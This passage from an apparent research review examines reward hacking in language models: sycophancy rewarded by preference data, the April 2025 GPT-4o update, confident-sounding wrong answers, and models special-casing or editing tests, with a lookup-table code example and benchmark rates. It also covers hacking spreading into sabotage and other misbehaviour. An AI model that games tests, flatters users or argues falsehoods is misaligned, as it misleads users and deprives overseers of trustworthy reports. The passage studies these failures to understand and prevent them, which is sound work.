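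They then had a different model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected response became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it.

The share of 30 to 40 per cent is less certain than the direction of these changes. For supportive responses, the model was instructed not to admit that the user could be wrong, which may have produced a more assured style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured assertiveness or an encouraging manner as well as agreement, and that they did not control for length. Some prompts also contained no mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asked for the assistant's favourite colour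 and suggested blue. On the remaining 60 to 70 per cent of prompts, the reward did not favour agreement, which fits the mixed results that Sharma's group found.

Their proposed remedy is a penalty for endorsing a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making endorsement more common. In the notation above, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

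In the example with 56 per cent of annotators, $\lambda$ is 0.24, which cancels the gap and returns the rate of endorsement to 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model. It therefore does not reduce the sycophancy already in the reference model.

Shapira and colleagues did not test this penalty in training. It needs a detector that recognises endorsements, and it applies only when the user is known to be wrong. Endorsement can be implicit, as when a response accepts a false premise without comment, so any detector will make errors, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit those errors. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and got less sycophantic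 responses when they used the adjusted reward to pick the best of several responses.

AI judges can introduce the same incentive without any human preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead a judge to favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony nevertheless rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also made a rubric favouring the opposite of each value.

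They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric using GRPO. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.9 per cent with their opposites, and it was higher with the emphasising rubric for all 20 values. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at the end, so longer training might have widened it further. The effect is modest for values selected to produce it, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions. Training with a neutral judge resulted in 37.9 per cent inappropriate agreement, so most of this model's inappropriate agreement did not come from the rubrics.

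### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first account of the update, explains that the company had meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive. OpenAI teaches its models partly through signals such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. For this update, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

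A thumbs-up is an imperfect proxy because it records only the user's first reaction. Someone who describes a plan to quit a job may welcome an enthusiastic response and regret it a month later. The person giving the rating also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preferences collected this way produce more sycophantic rewards than preferences from independent annotators, because people may favour responses that match their own beliefs. Figures from Chatbot Arena partly support this conjecture. Its voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims much more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did, but the crowdworkers had a slightly stronger preference for agreement across all claims.

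OpenAI tests its updates before release, and Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, praised the company for describing that process in detail. The tests did not stop OpenAI from releasing this update. A test that only measures whether people like a new model has the same flaw as the thumbs-up signal.

As a remedy, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and to add more personalisation features that let users control how ChatGPT behaves. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, though it can only be measured late and depends on much besides the model's answers. Personalisation may make sycophancy worse, at least when it means giving the model information about the user.

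### Rates in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured that effect in 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to elicit agreement with a claim that didn't deserve it. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, with some Claude models close to zero. Current training methods therefore don't inevitably produce sycophancy, although a low rate on one test doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

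The models gave in most often to users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for the most open users.

A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised the average rate by 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long unrelated conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so extra text alone does not explain the effect. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the rate was 2.4 points higher than with no added context. These rates come from a stress test and do not measure how often real users encounter the behaviour.

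### A preference for certainty

A model's tone is calibrated if its claims are right as often as the tone implies. Claims it calls "almost certain" should nearly always be right, while those it qualifies with "possibly" should often turn out wrong. If a model calls everything almost certain, readers can't tell from its tone which claims to check.

Annotators can teach a model to do this without valuing overconfidence as such. Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly 40 per cent of the time and can state each answer either flatly or with a hedge. An annotator who knows the answer chooses the flat version 80 per cent of the time if it is right and 20 per cent if it is wrong. An annotator who doesn't know chooses the flat version 60 per cent of the time, because it sounds more competent. If annotators know the answer in a fraction $v$ of cases, the flat version wins with probability

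$$v\,(0.8\times 0.4 + 0.2\times 0.6) + 0.6\,(1-v) = 0.6 - 0.16\,v.$$

If annotators know a quarter of the answers, the flat tone wins 56 per cent of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones will learn a bonus of 0.24 for a flat tone on all of them. This gap is the same as in the sycophancy example, and training can magnify it in the same way. The hedge would win more than half the time only if annotators knew more than 62.5 per cent of the answers.

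There is less direct evidence for this preference than for preferences for length or agreement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Hosking and others for the claim that people approve flawed responses when they are assertive. Bhattacharjee's group found signs of a similar preference in AI judges. Of the 50 values that most strongly led a judge to favour sycophantic responses, 76 per cent also led it to favour unwarranted certainty. These were the most extreme of about 3,600 values, so the figure does not describe a typical judge, but it suggests that a rubric meant to encourage something else can accidentally reward overconfidence.

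### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more persuasive to people. The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. They trained it with PPO, using one reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The second task was programming, where the proxy reward was passing two simple tests.

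They then paid people to judge the results. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes each to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage available. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes each and could write tests and run the code. The judges earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The approval column in the table shows the increase in the share of outputs that the judges considered correct.

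| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate before RLHF | Judges' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance.

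The most telling measure is how often people accepted a wrong answer. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Acceptance rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the Chatbot Arena one. For wrong programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The judges also became more confident in their wrong judgments after RLHF.

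This is strong evidence that training can improve persuasion without improving accuracy, because the correct answers came from a separate source and the final evaluators were people who had not supplied the reward. The evaluators' feedback suggests that the question-answering models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The evidence about tone is weaker, because a confident tone could have helped but the results do not isolate its effect. The models were also small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time.

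### How wide the two exploits are

Endorsement is fairly broad over responses, because a model can tell a user that muscle turns into fat in many different ways. Shapira and colleagues compared 64 such responses per prompt, so the reward for endorsement they found on about a third of prompts did not depend on one exact wording. The advantage of sycophancy depends on the honest alternative, though. Claude 2's reward model nearly always scored the endorsement above a bare correction, but did so much less often when the correction included an explanation.

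Sycophancy is rewarded on fewer prompts than padding. It requires the user to have stated or implied a view, and even then it was not rewarded on average for most prompts in Shapira's test. The evidence conflicts on how widely evaluators favour it. The three reward models favoured agreement on similar shares of prompts, but Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no such preference. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* and other early work also led to the view that people generally prefer sycophantic assistants, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites findings that people trust sycophantic responses even when these affect their decisions. The differences between datasets suggest that the preference depends on who is judging and what they are asked.

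A confident tone could apply to any factual question, even when the user hasn't expressed an opinion. It also survives most rewordings, although adding "I may be wrong about this" would weaken it. Its reward should depend mainly on whether the evaluator can check the answer. The exploit would then be broad over prompts that evaluators find hard, but on easy ones confidence would add no reward or even reduce it. The exploit is plausibly broad over evaluators too, since people and the reward models trained on their choices struggle with many of the same questions, but nobody has established this as firmly as for length.

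The evidence on how wide a region of weight space sycophancy occupies is as indirect as it was for padding. A paragraph about the user is enough to increase sycophancy, but that does not show how much random change to the weights the behaviour would survive.

### More raters, or better-informed ones

Adding raters averages out their independent errors but not a preference they share. If each rater chooses the endorsement with probability 0.56, a larger sample only measures the 56 per cent more precisely. Majority voting amplifies the preference. With five independent raters, the endorsement wins 61 per cent of majority votes, and with 101 it wins 89 per cent. A reward model trained on the five-rater votes would learn a reward gap of 0.45, compared with 0.24 if it were trained on individual choices.

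The same arithmetic helps when most raters favour the truth. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a convincing endorsement and a helpful correction of each misconception, and collected five judgements per pair. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so combining judgements should help on average, as Sharma and colleagues suggest. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they had no internet access, so their mistakes probably came more from not knowing the answer than from wanting to please anyone. Adding raters with the same gaps in their knowledge would help little on the hard cases.

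Better-informed raters are a more promising remedy because they change the preference itself. In the tone example, raising the share of answers that annotators know from 25 to 80 per cent lowers the flat version's win rate from 56 to 47 per cent, so optimisation then favours the hedged version. More time can also help raters. The official answers to the QuALITY questions come from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, and Wen and colleagues trust these answers enough to treat them as the truth. However, those people were not reading arguments that a trained model had written to persuade them.

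Giving the people who supply the training data more time may not be enough. Evaluators with no time limit made the judgements used to train Wen's task-specific reward model, but training a policy on that reward model still made wrong answers more convincing to readers who had three minutes. The reward model may have failed to learn what careful evaluators noticed, or the policy may have found arguments unlike any the evaluators had seen.

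The student programmers' error rate also rose, by 14 points, even though they could program and could run every program they judged. In a pilot study, similar judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the policy had learned to write partly wrong programs that passed such tests.

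## Code that satisfies the tests and not the task

A program can pass its tests without doing the task, because a test suite covers only a few inputs and the program can treat those inputs differently from all others. Tests like those in Wen's programming experiment have this weakness even though they look like a better proxy than human approval, since neither flattery nor a confident tone helps a program return the right value.

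Special-casing means writing code that recognises or hard-codes the tested cases instead of solving the problem. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) distinguishes hard-coding, where the program directly outputs the expected values, from special-casing, where the solution is not general enough. This section uses "special-casing" for both because both can pass every test.

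### Three tests and two programs

Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a whole number $n$ is prime. The prompt shows three tests, in which 7 and 13 are prime and 9 is not. Here are two ways to fill in the function:

```python
# Lookup table
return n in (7, 13)

# Trial division
if n < 2: return False
d = 2
while d*d <= n:
    if n % d == 0: return False
    d += 1
return True
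```

The lookup table returns "prime" for 7 and 13 and "not prime" for everything else. Trial division checks every possible divisor up to the square root of $n$. Both programs pass all three tests and receive the same proxy reward, but only trial division does the task in the prompt.

The table is narrow in the sense that one changed test breaks it. If 17 replaces 13, the table wrongly answers "not prime". But the test must change after the model has written its code, because if the prompt already contains 17, the model can put 17 in the table.

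The table is a single response to a single prompt, produced by a general disposition to make the visible tests pass by whatever means work. It is useless for any other task, so in a training set of 10,000 tasks, each worth one point, it can raise the average reward by at most 0.0001. The disposition can earn reward on every task whose tests the model can read. If the model can read all the tests and solves 60 per cent of the tasks honestly, special-casing the rest raises the average from 0.6 to 1.

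Reinforcement learning can strengthen the disposition to special-case tests because all the tasks share the same weights. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task that is too hard for it. Seven honest attempts fail, and one passes by using a lookup table. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the group's average and standard deviation, so the passing attempt scores $(1-0.125)/0.33$, or about 2.6. On an easy task where seven of the eight attempts pass, each passing attempt scores about 0.4, whether or not it special-cases. GRPO therefore reinforces special-casing most strongly on tasks the model can't solve.

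### The fragility of correct programs

Programming doesn't fit well with the premise that intended behaviour occupies flatter regions than exploits do. Deleting the equals sign from `d*d <= n` makes trial division classify the square of every prime, such as 9 or 25, as prime. The damaged program still classifies 96 of the numbers from 1 to 100 correctly, but it fails the test for 9 and earns nothing if the reward requires passing every test. The lookup table classifies only 77 of these numbers correctly and earns the full reward.

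The visible tests miss other errors. Changing `n < 2` to `n < 1` makes the program classify 1 as prime, and all three tests still pass. If only a fully correct program counts as success, two programs that differ by one character can have very different true rewards, the kind of jump the Lipschitz assumption rules out.

The lookup table is also fragile, since changing 7 to 8 breaks it. But it has only 19 characters that can go wrong, compared with 86 for trial division without its indentation and comments. If each character had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and any wrong character broke the program, the table would still work 83 per cent of the time and trial division 42 per cent. A training method that perturbed the text of a program, as Kim and Sim's method perturbs the pixels of an image, would then favour the table.

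More tests reverse this comparison. A table of the first thirty primes takes more than 100 characters, while a trial-division program stays the same length. The correct program is therefore most likely to be more fragile than the special-cased one when a task is hard and has few tests, which is also when special-casing is most advantageous.

Counting characters can exaggerate the distance between programs that do the same thing. Someone could rename the variable `d`, or use a different algorithm, and still have a correct program. Lookup tables can also be written in different ways, such as a list, a dictionary or a series of if-statements. A measure based on what programs compute would make both behaviours look wider, and it isn't obvious which would gain more.

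### System cards and impossible tasks

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported special-casing in a model the company was about to release. As a coding agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally returned the values the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests. It typically did so after several general solutions had failed. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the reward for special-casing is greatest on tasks the model can't otherwise solve. But we can't tell from this pattern alone how the model acquired the habit.

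Such cases are difficult to count in ordinary work because someone has to read the code and decide whether a solution is special-cased or merely poor. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the task, so that a program can pass only by violating the specification. In the prime-number example, the test for 7 would expect "not prime".

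They applied this to 103 algorithm problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which models repair real software projects. They made two versions of each task, one with the expected result of a single test changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test. Models could read and edit the tests, and each could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures.

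GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the algorithm problems with one altered test. These figures count passes by any method. On the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited them.

Models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, which is surprising if special-casing is a last resort for hard problems. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may have to understand a large project before it can cheat on it.

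The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated on the algorithm problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92 per cent of the time under looser instructions, which still told it to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and 1 per cent of the time under the strictest instructions. The strictest instructions still left OpenAI's o3 at 33 per cent, and on the SWE-bench tasks they lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Giving GPT-5 a way to flag a faulty task and stop lowered its rate on SWE-bench to 9 per cent. None of these changes altered the weights, so the same model can special-case very often or very rarely depending on its instructions.

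Some of the passes may come from models misunderstanding the task. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the task and justified it as compatibility with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a mistake. The benchmark also removes every honest way to pass, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

Newer models still cheat on such tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following cheating rates on impossible coding problems.

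| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that discourages hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Mythos Preview had the lowest hacking rates of any model Anthropic had tested up to then, but it still hacked one in five problems when the prompt discouraged hacking. These percentages are not comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*, which used different tasks and prompts.

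### How far hacking spreads to other tasks

Models can get more reward on many tasks by special-casing visible tests, but a model that learned to do this on one kind of task won't necessarily do so on another. To check whether the habit transfers, researchers train a model on tasks it can hack and then measure how often it hacks new ones.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit the file that tests the answer. A wrong answer that passes the test counts as a hack. Of eight models trained on the puzzle with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack.

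They then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 per cent of which were hacks. After that, reinforcement learning made several of these models hack, and by the end Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96 per cent of the puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack, despite being fine-tuned on the same solutions.

The researchers next gave the models a set of ordinary programming problems called HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. Another language model then looked for hard-coded answers in each solution that passed the visible tests. The table shows the share of these solutions that it classed as hacks.

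| Model | Before any training on puzzles | After reinforcement learning on puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

The rate for a third model, Qwen3-8B, was 3 per cent after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. Rates were lower on a second, harder set of problems. The checker agreed with human annotators reasonably well but far from perfectly, so the percentages are uncertain.

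On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B had nearly always cheated by disabling the test. On HumanEval, the models copied expected answers into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit the reward rather than one particular technique. This is good evidence that the disposition spreads between coding tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether it spreads further.

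How far exploiting spreads to new types of exploit can also depend on whether the prompt asks for it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5 per cent. Qwen had evidently learned how to exploit unfamiliar tests but had little tendency to do so unasked. EleutherAI also found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly under reinforcement learning, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

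*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that hacking led to other kinds of misbehaviour. Models that learned to hack Anthropic's own coding tasks also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the available hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most runs. When the models read about the hacks in invented documents before reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs that relied on invented documents, the models that hacked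 misbehaved at an average rate of about 6 to 13 per cent across the tests, and most of the increase came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable coding tasks without telling them about any hacks. Both models learned to hack, and they hacked more often than before in unfamiliar settings, including *ImpossibleBench*. But the effect was weaker outside programming, and the models often tried the first exploit that came up and then stopped. The researchers found almost no wider misbehaviour. They think the models learned a set of strategies and a slight tendency to use them, and doubt that this amounts to a general disposition.

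Yudelson and Ivanov contrast their result with *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), in which Taylor and others fine-tuned models on invented conversations where the assistant hacks simple tasks. The hacking spread to unseen and more serious cases, and some of the models also became misaligned in other ways. Those models were trained on many finished examples of cheating, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to discover each hack themselves. That could explain part of the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

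The word "disposition" makes these findings seem to conflict more than they do. Khalifa's group tested the models on programming problems with visible tests and found that the tendency spread strongly. Yudelson and Ivanov looked at settings less like these and found that the spread weakened. A tendency mostly limited to coding tasks with visible tests would fit both results, and it would still be broad enough to increase reward throughout a typical training run for a coding assistant.

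The problem has persisted as training has grown. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues report on Hacker-Opus, a model they deliberately trained on hackable tasks, and write that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate when developers do large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic made a similar point in its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour.

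### Hidden tests and noisy weights

Tests that the model has not seen remove most of the reward for a lookup table. The table in the example answers 77 of the numbers from 1 to 100 correctly, so it passes ten tests drawn at random from that range with probability $0.77^{10}$, or about 7 per cent. If half of the tests use primes, the probability falls to 0.2 per cent. Trial division passes every time. The damaged version of trial division, which is wrong about four numbers in a hundred, passes ten random tests 66 per cent of the time, so unseen tests are better at catching a lookup table than a rare bug.

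In Zhong's experiment, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. It also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks, where honest programmers would use the tests too. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored much of the lost performance, but they could still special-case them.

Hidden tests can also show how much visible ones miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. A correct program should pass both kinds of test.

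Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was at most 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points for some with over 25,000. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but even the strongest had one.

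Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that writes every feature honestly but fails to make them work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Khalifa and colleagues make this point about their own experiment, so they used a separate checker to look for hard-coded answers.

Hidden tests can also miss hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that agents often combine a general algorithm with special cases, so their programs pass many of the hidden tests. It also reports that language models reading the code detected hacks much more effectively than hidden tests did. This is a problem for measurement more than for training, because a special case earns no extra reward on a test the model has never seen.

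Random sampling is a weaker perturbation. Khalifa's hacking version of Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3 per cent of puzzles when it always wrote the most probable token and on 85.0 per cent when it sampled at random. A smaller model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone cheated on about 60 per cent under both settings. The tendency to hack is therefore fairly robust to random variation in a model's own responses.

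Adding noise to the weights may not select against special-casing either. Evolution strategies would give each noisy copy of the model the same visible tests, and any copy that still reads them and hard-codes the answers would earn the full reward. The weights don't need to store the numbers 7 and 13, because the copy can take them from the prompt. If small changes to the weights leave that ability intact, models with slightly different weights will score as well as the original special-casing model.

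The same noise might do more harm to honest solutions, because a correct program for a hard task depends on getting many steps right. No published experiment seems to have added noise to the weights of a special-casing model and measured how its visible and hidden test scores change. If the visible score stayed high while the hidden score stayed low, a preference for robust weights would protect the exploit.

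## Whether broad behaviour means a flat region of weights

The evidence about padding, flattery, confident tone and special-cased tests concerns behaviour, while the optimisers mostly act on weights. A defender of robust optimisation can therefore accept all of this evidence and keep the defence. If a policy stopped padding whenever its weights moved slightly, a preference for flat regions could still filter the padding out, no matter how many prompts it raised the reward on. Rebutting this defence requires either an argument that broad behaviour tends to come from flat regions of weights or a measurement showing that it does.

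### An argument from simplicity and nearness

Padding is a simple behaviour that earns reward on many prompts, so a network doesn't need a separate mechanism for each prompt. The starting model also pads some of its answers already. If a behaviour is simple and close to what the starting model already does, many different small changes to the weights should produce it. The weights that produce padding would then fill a large region around the trained policy, and the policy would probably still pad if noise were added to its weights.

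This is plausible, but an exploit that is near the starting model, and so easier for training to find, need not occupy a wider region of weights. Suppose the starting model shows a habit in a quarter of its responses and an exploit in one in a million, and training raises both to 95 per cent. In log-odds, the habit rises from −1.1 to 2.9 and the rare exploit from −13.8 to 2.9, about four times as far. Once both have reached 2.9, any change that lowers the log-odds by 2.9 brings either one down to 50 per cent.

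Having many solutions doesn't guarantee a wide region either. In the two-weight network described earlier, infinitely many pairs of weights compute the same function, but the loss is still sharp around the pairs near the axis.

An exploit could even be sharper because it works on many prompts. Suppose the reward is averaged over 100 prompts, and the reward on each prompt falls by $x^2/2$ when the weights move a distance $x$ in one particular direction. If the policy uses a different trick for each prompt, and each trick has its own direction, moving one unit along any of these directions lowers the average reward by 0.005. If the policy uses one habit for all the prompts, the directions coincide and the same move lowers the average reward by 0.5. Sharpness-aware minimisation would penalise the shared habit much more, because it looks for the worst direction. Evolution strategies would penalise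 both equally, because noise of scale $\sigma$ in every weight lowers the average reward by $\sigma^2/2$ on average in both cases.

Chang and Khanna (2025) studied a similar contrast in supervised learning in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*. They define coherence as how much the error on different training examples curves in the same directions. In the example above, coherence would be 100 for the shared habit and 1 for the separate tricks. According to their theory, training can settle at a sharper minimum if its coherence is high, which offsets the extra sharpness of a shared habit. Sharpness-aware minimisation penalises curvature most when it comes from only a few examples, so it favours a general rule over memorised cases.

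If this carries over to rewards, the method would favour one habit of padding over a different trick for every prompt. That would support the argument that broad exploits are more stable. But the theory treats the error as quadratic near a minimum, and Chang and Khanna tested it on two-layer networks, so applying it to a language model is a guess.

### Harmful advice that spreads

Some evidence comes from language models fine-tuned only on insecure code or risky financial tips, which may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The broader behaviour is odd because a model that gave bad advice only about code or money would fit the training data just as well.

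*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Soligo and others which found that general misalignment is much easier to achieve than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang's group then looked for training runs that avoided general misalignment. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell, hoping that some runs would end at a different minimum. A successful run would have fitted the training data better than another run and also given better answers to general questions. The largest such advantage shrank as they enlarged the evaluation sample, which suggests that it was mostly noise. They conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all cause general misalignment.

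This is evidence that a broad behaviour can be easier for a network to learn than a narrow one. But it concerns misaligned advice learned by imitating examples, not length bias or sycophancy learned from a reward. It also compares general and narrow versions of the same bad behaviour. The defence against reward hacking depends on whether padding occupies a flatter region of weights than answering well without padding, which this comparison doesn't measure.

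Broad misalignment may also be easy to undo. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning again produced broad misalignment, but the effect was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A small number of aligned examples seemed to erase it almost immediately, though this was mostly an artefact of response length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and alignment.

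A behaviour that further training can remove may still be flat under random noise in the weights. Further training moves the weights in a direction chosen to change the behaviour, and random noise would almost never point in that direction.

### A trait along one direction

The same distinction matters if a trait corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each token. Zhang and colleagues describe an OpenAI study that looked for such directions for different "personas" and checked which became more prominent in misaligned models. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited signs of a stable internal signature of misalignment.

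Suppose sycophancy did have such a direction in a layer with 4,000 activations, and moving the activations 10 units against it stopped the flattery. A random shift of 10 units would typically move them only $10/\sqrt{4000}$, or about 0.16 units, along that direction. Random noise would therefore hardly affect the flattery, even though someone who knew the direction could remove the flattery with a small edit of the same size.

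That would make sycophancy robust to random changes in the activations but fragile under a targeted one. We still wouldn't know how flat the trait is in weight space, because many weights help compute those activations, and noise in all of them could disturb the trait in ways we can't predict from the direction alone. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for the weight direction that lowers total reward fastest, and moving along it could garble the model's grammar while leaving the flattery intact.

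### Shortcuts under sharpness-aware minimisation

Research on image classifiers is more informative about which features an optimiser picks up. A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the training labels but is not the one its designers intended. In 2020, Shah and others found that ordinary training tends to learn only the simplest features that are enough for the task. By analogy, a policy might learn to write long answers well before it learns to write correct ones.

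How simple a feature is depends partly on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes classifiers trained on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, where the digit is the simpler feature. Changing only the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, could shift which part of the collage the classifier relied on. A behaviour that looks simple to a person may therefore not be simple for every architecture.

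Sharpness-aware minimisation changes this tendency unexpectedly. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) trained classifiers on four image datasets in which two features each predicted the label. They tested how well a simple classifier could predict each feature from the network's internal representation. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

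| Images (easier feature, harder feature) | Easier, ordinary training | Easier, sharpness-aware | Harder, ordinary training | Harder, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (hair colour, gender) | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Birds (type of bird, background) | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| Digits with photographs (digit, photograph) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Digits with clothing (digit, clothing) | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

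The harder feature became easier to read in all four cases, although the improvements for backgrounds and clothing were small compared with the variation between runs. Springer and colleagues trace the effect to two changes in the updates. The method weights the training examples more equally, and it slows the learning of features the network has already learned well.

This helps a designer whose intended feature is the harder one. But the network kept the easier feature too, so the corresponding policy would give better answers and still pad them. In the bird images, the harder feature was the background, which is a shortcut if the goal is to identify birds, and the method strengthened that too.

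The error rates also show only what information the network contains. To use that information, Springer's group retrained the last layer on new data. To test the individual features, they needed data in which the two features were no longer correlated. A developer would already have to know that padding was the problem to assemble such data for it.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, derived a related effect mathematically. They studied a very small network in which the influence of each input feature grows at the rate

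$$r_j = 2\mu_j\left(1 - \frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{n}\right),$$

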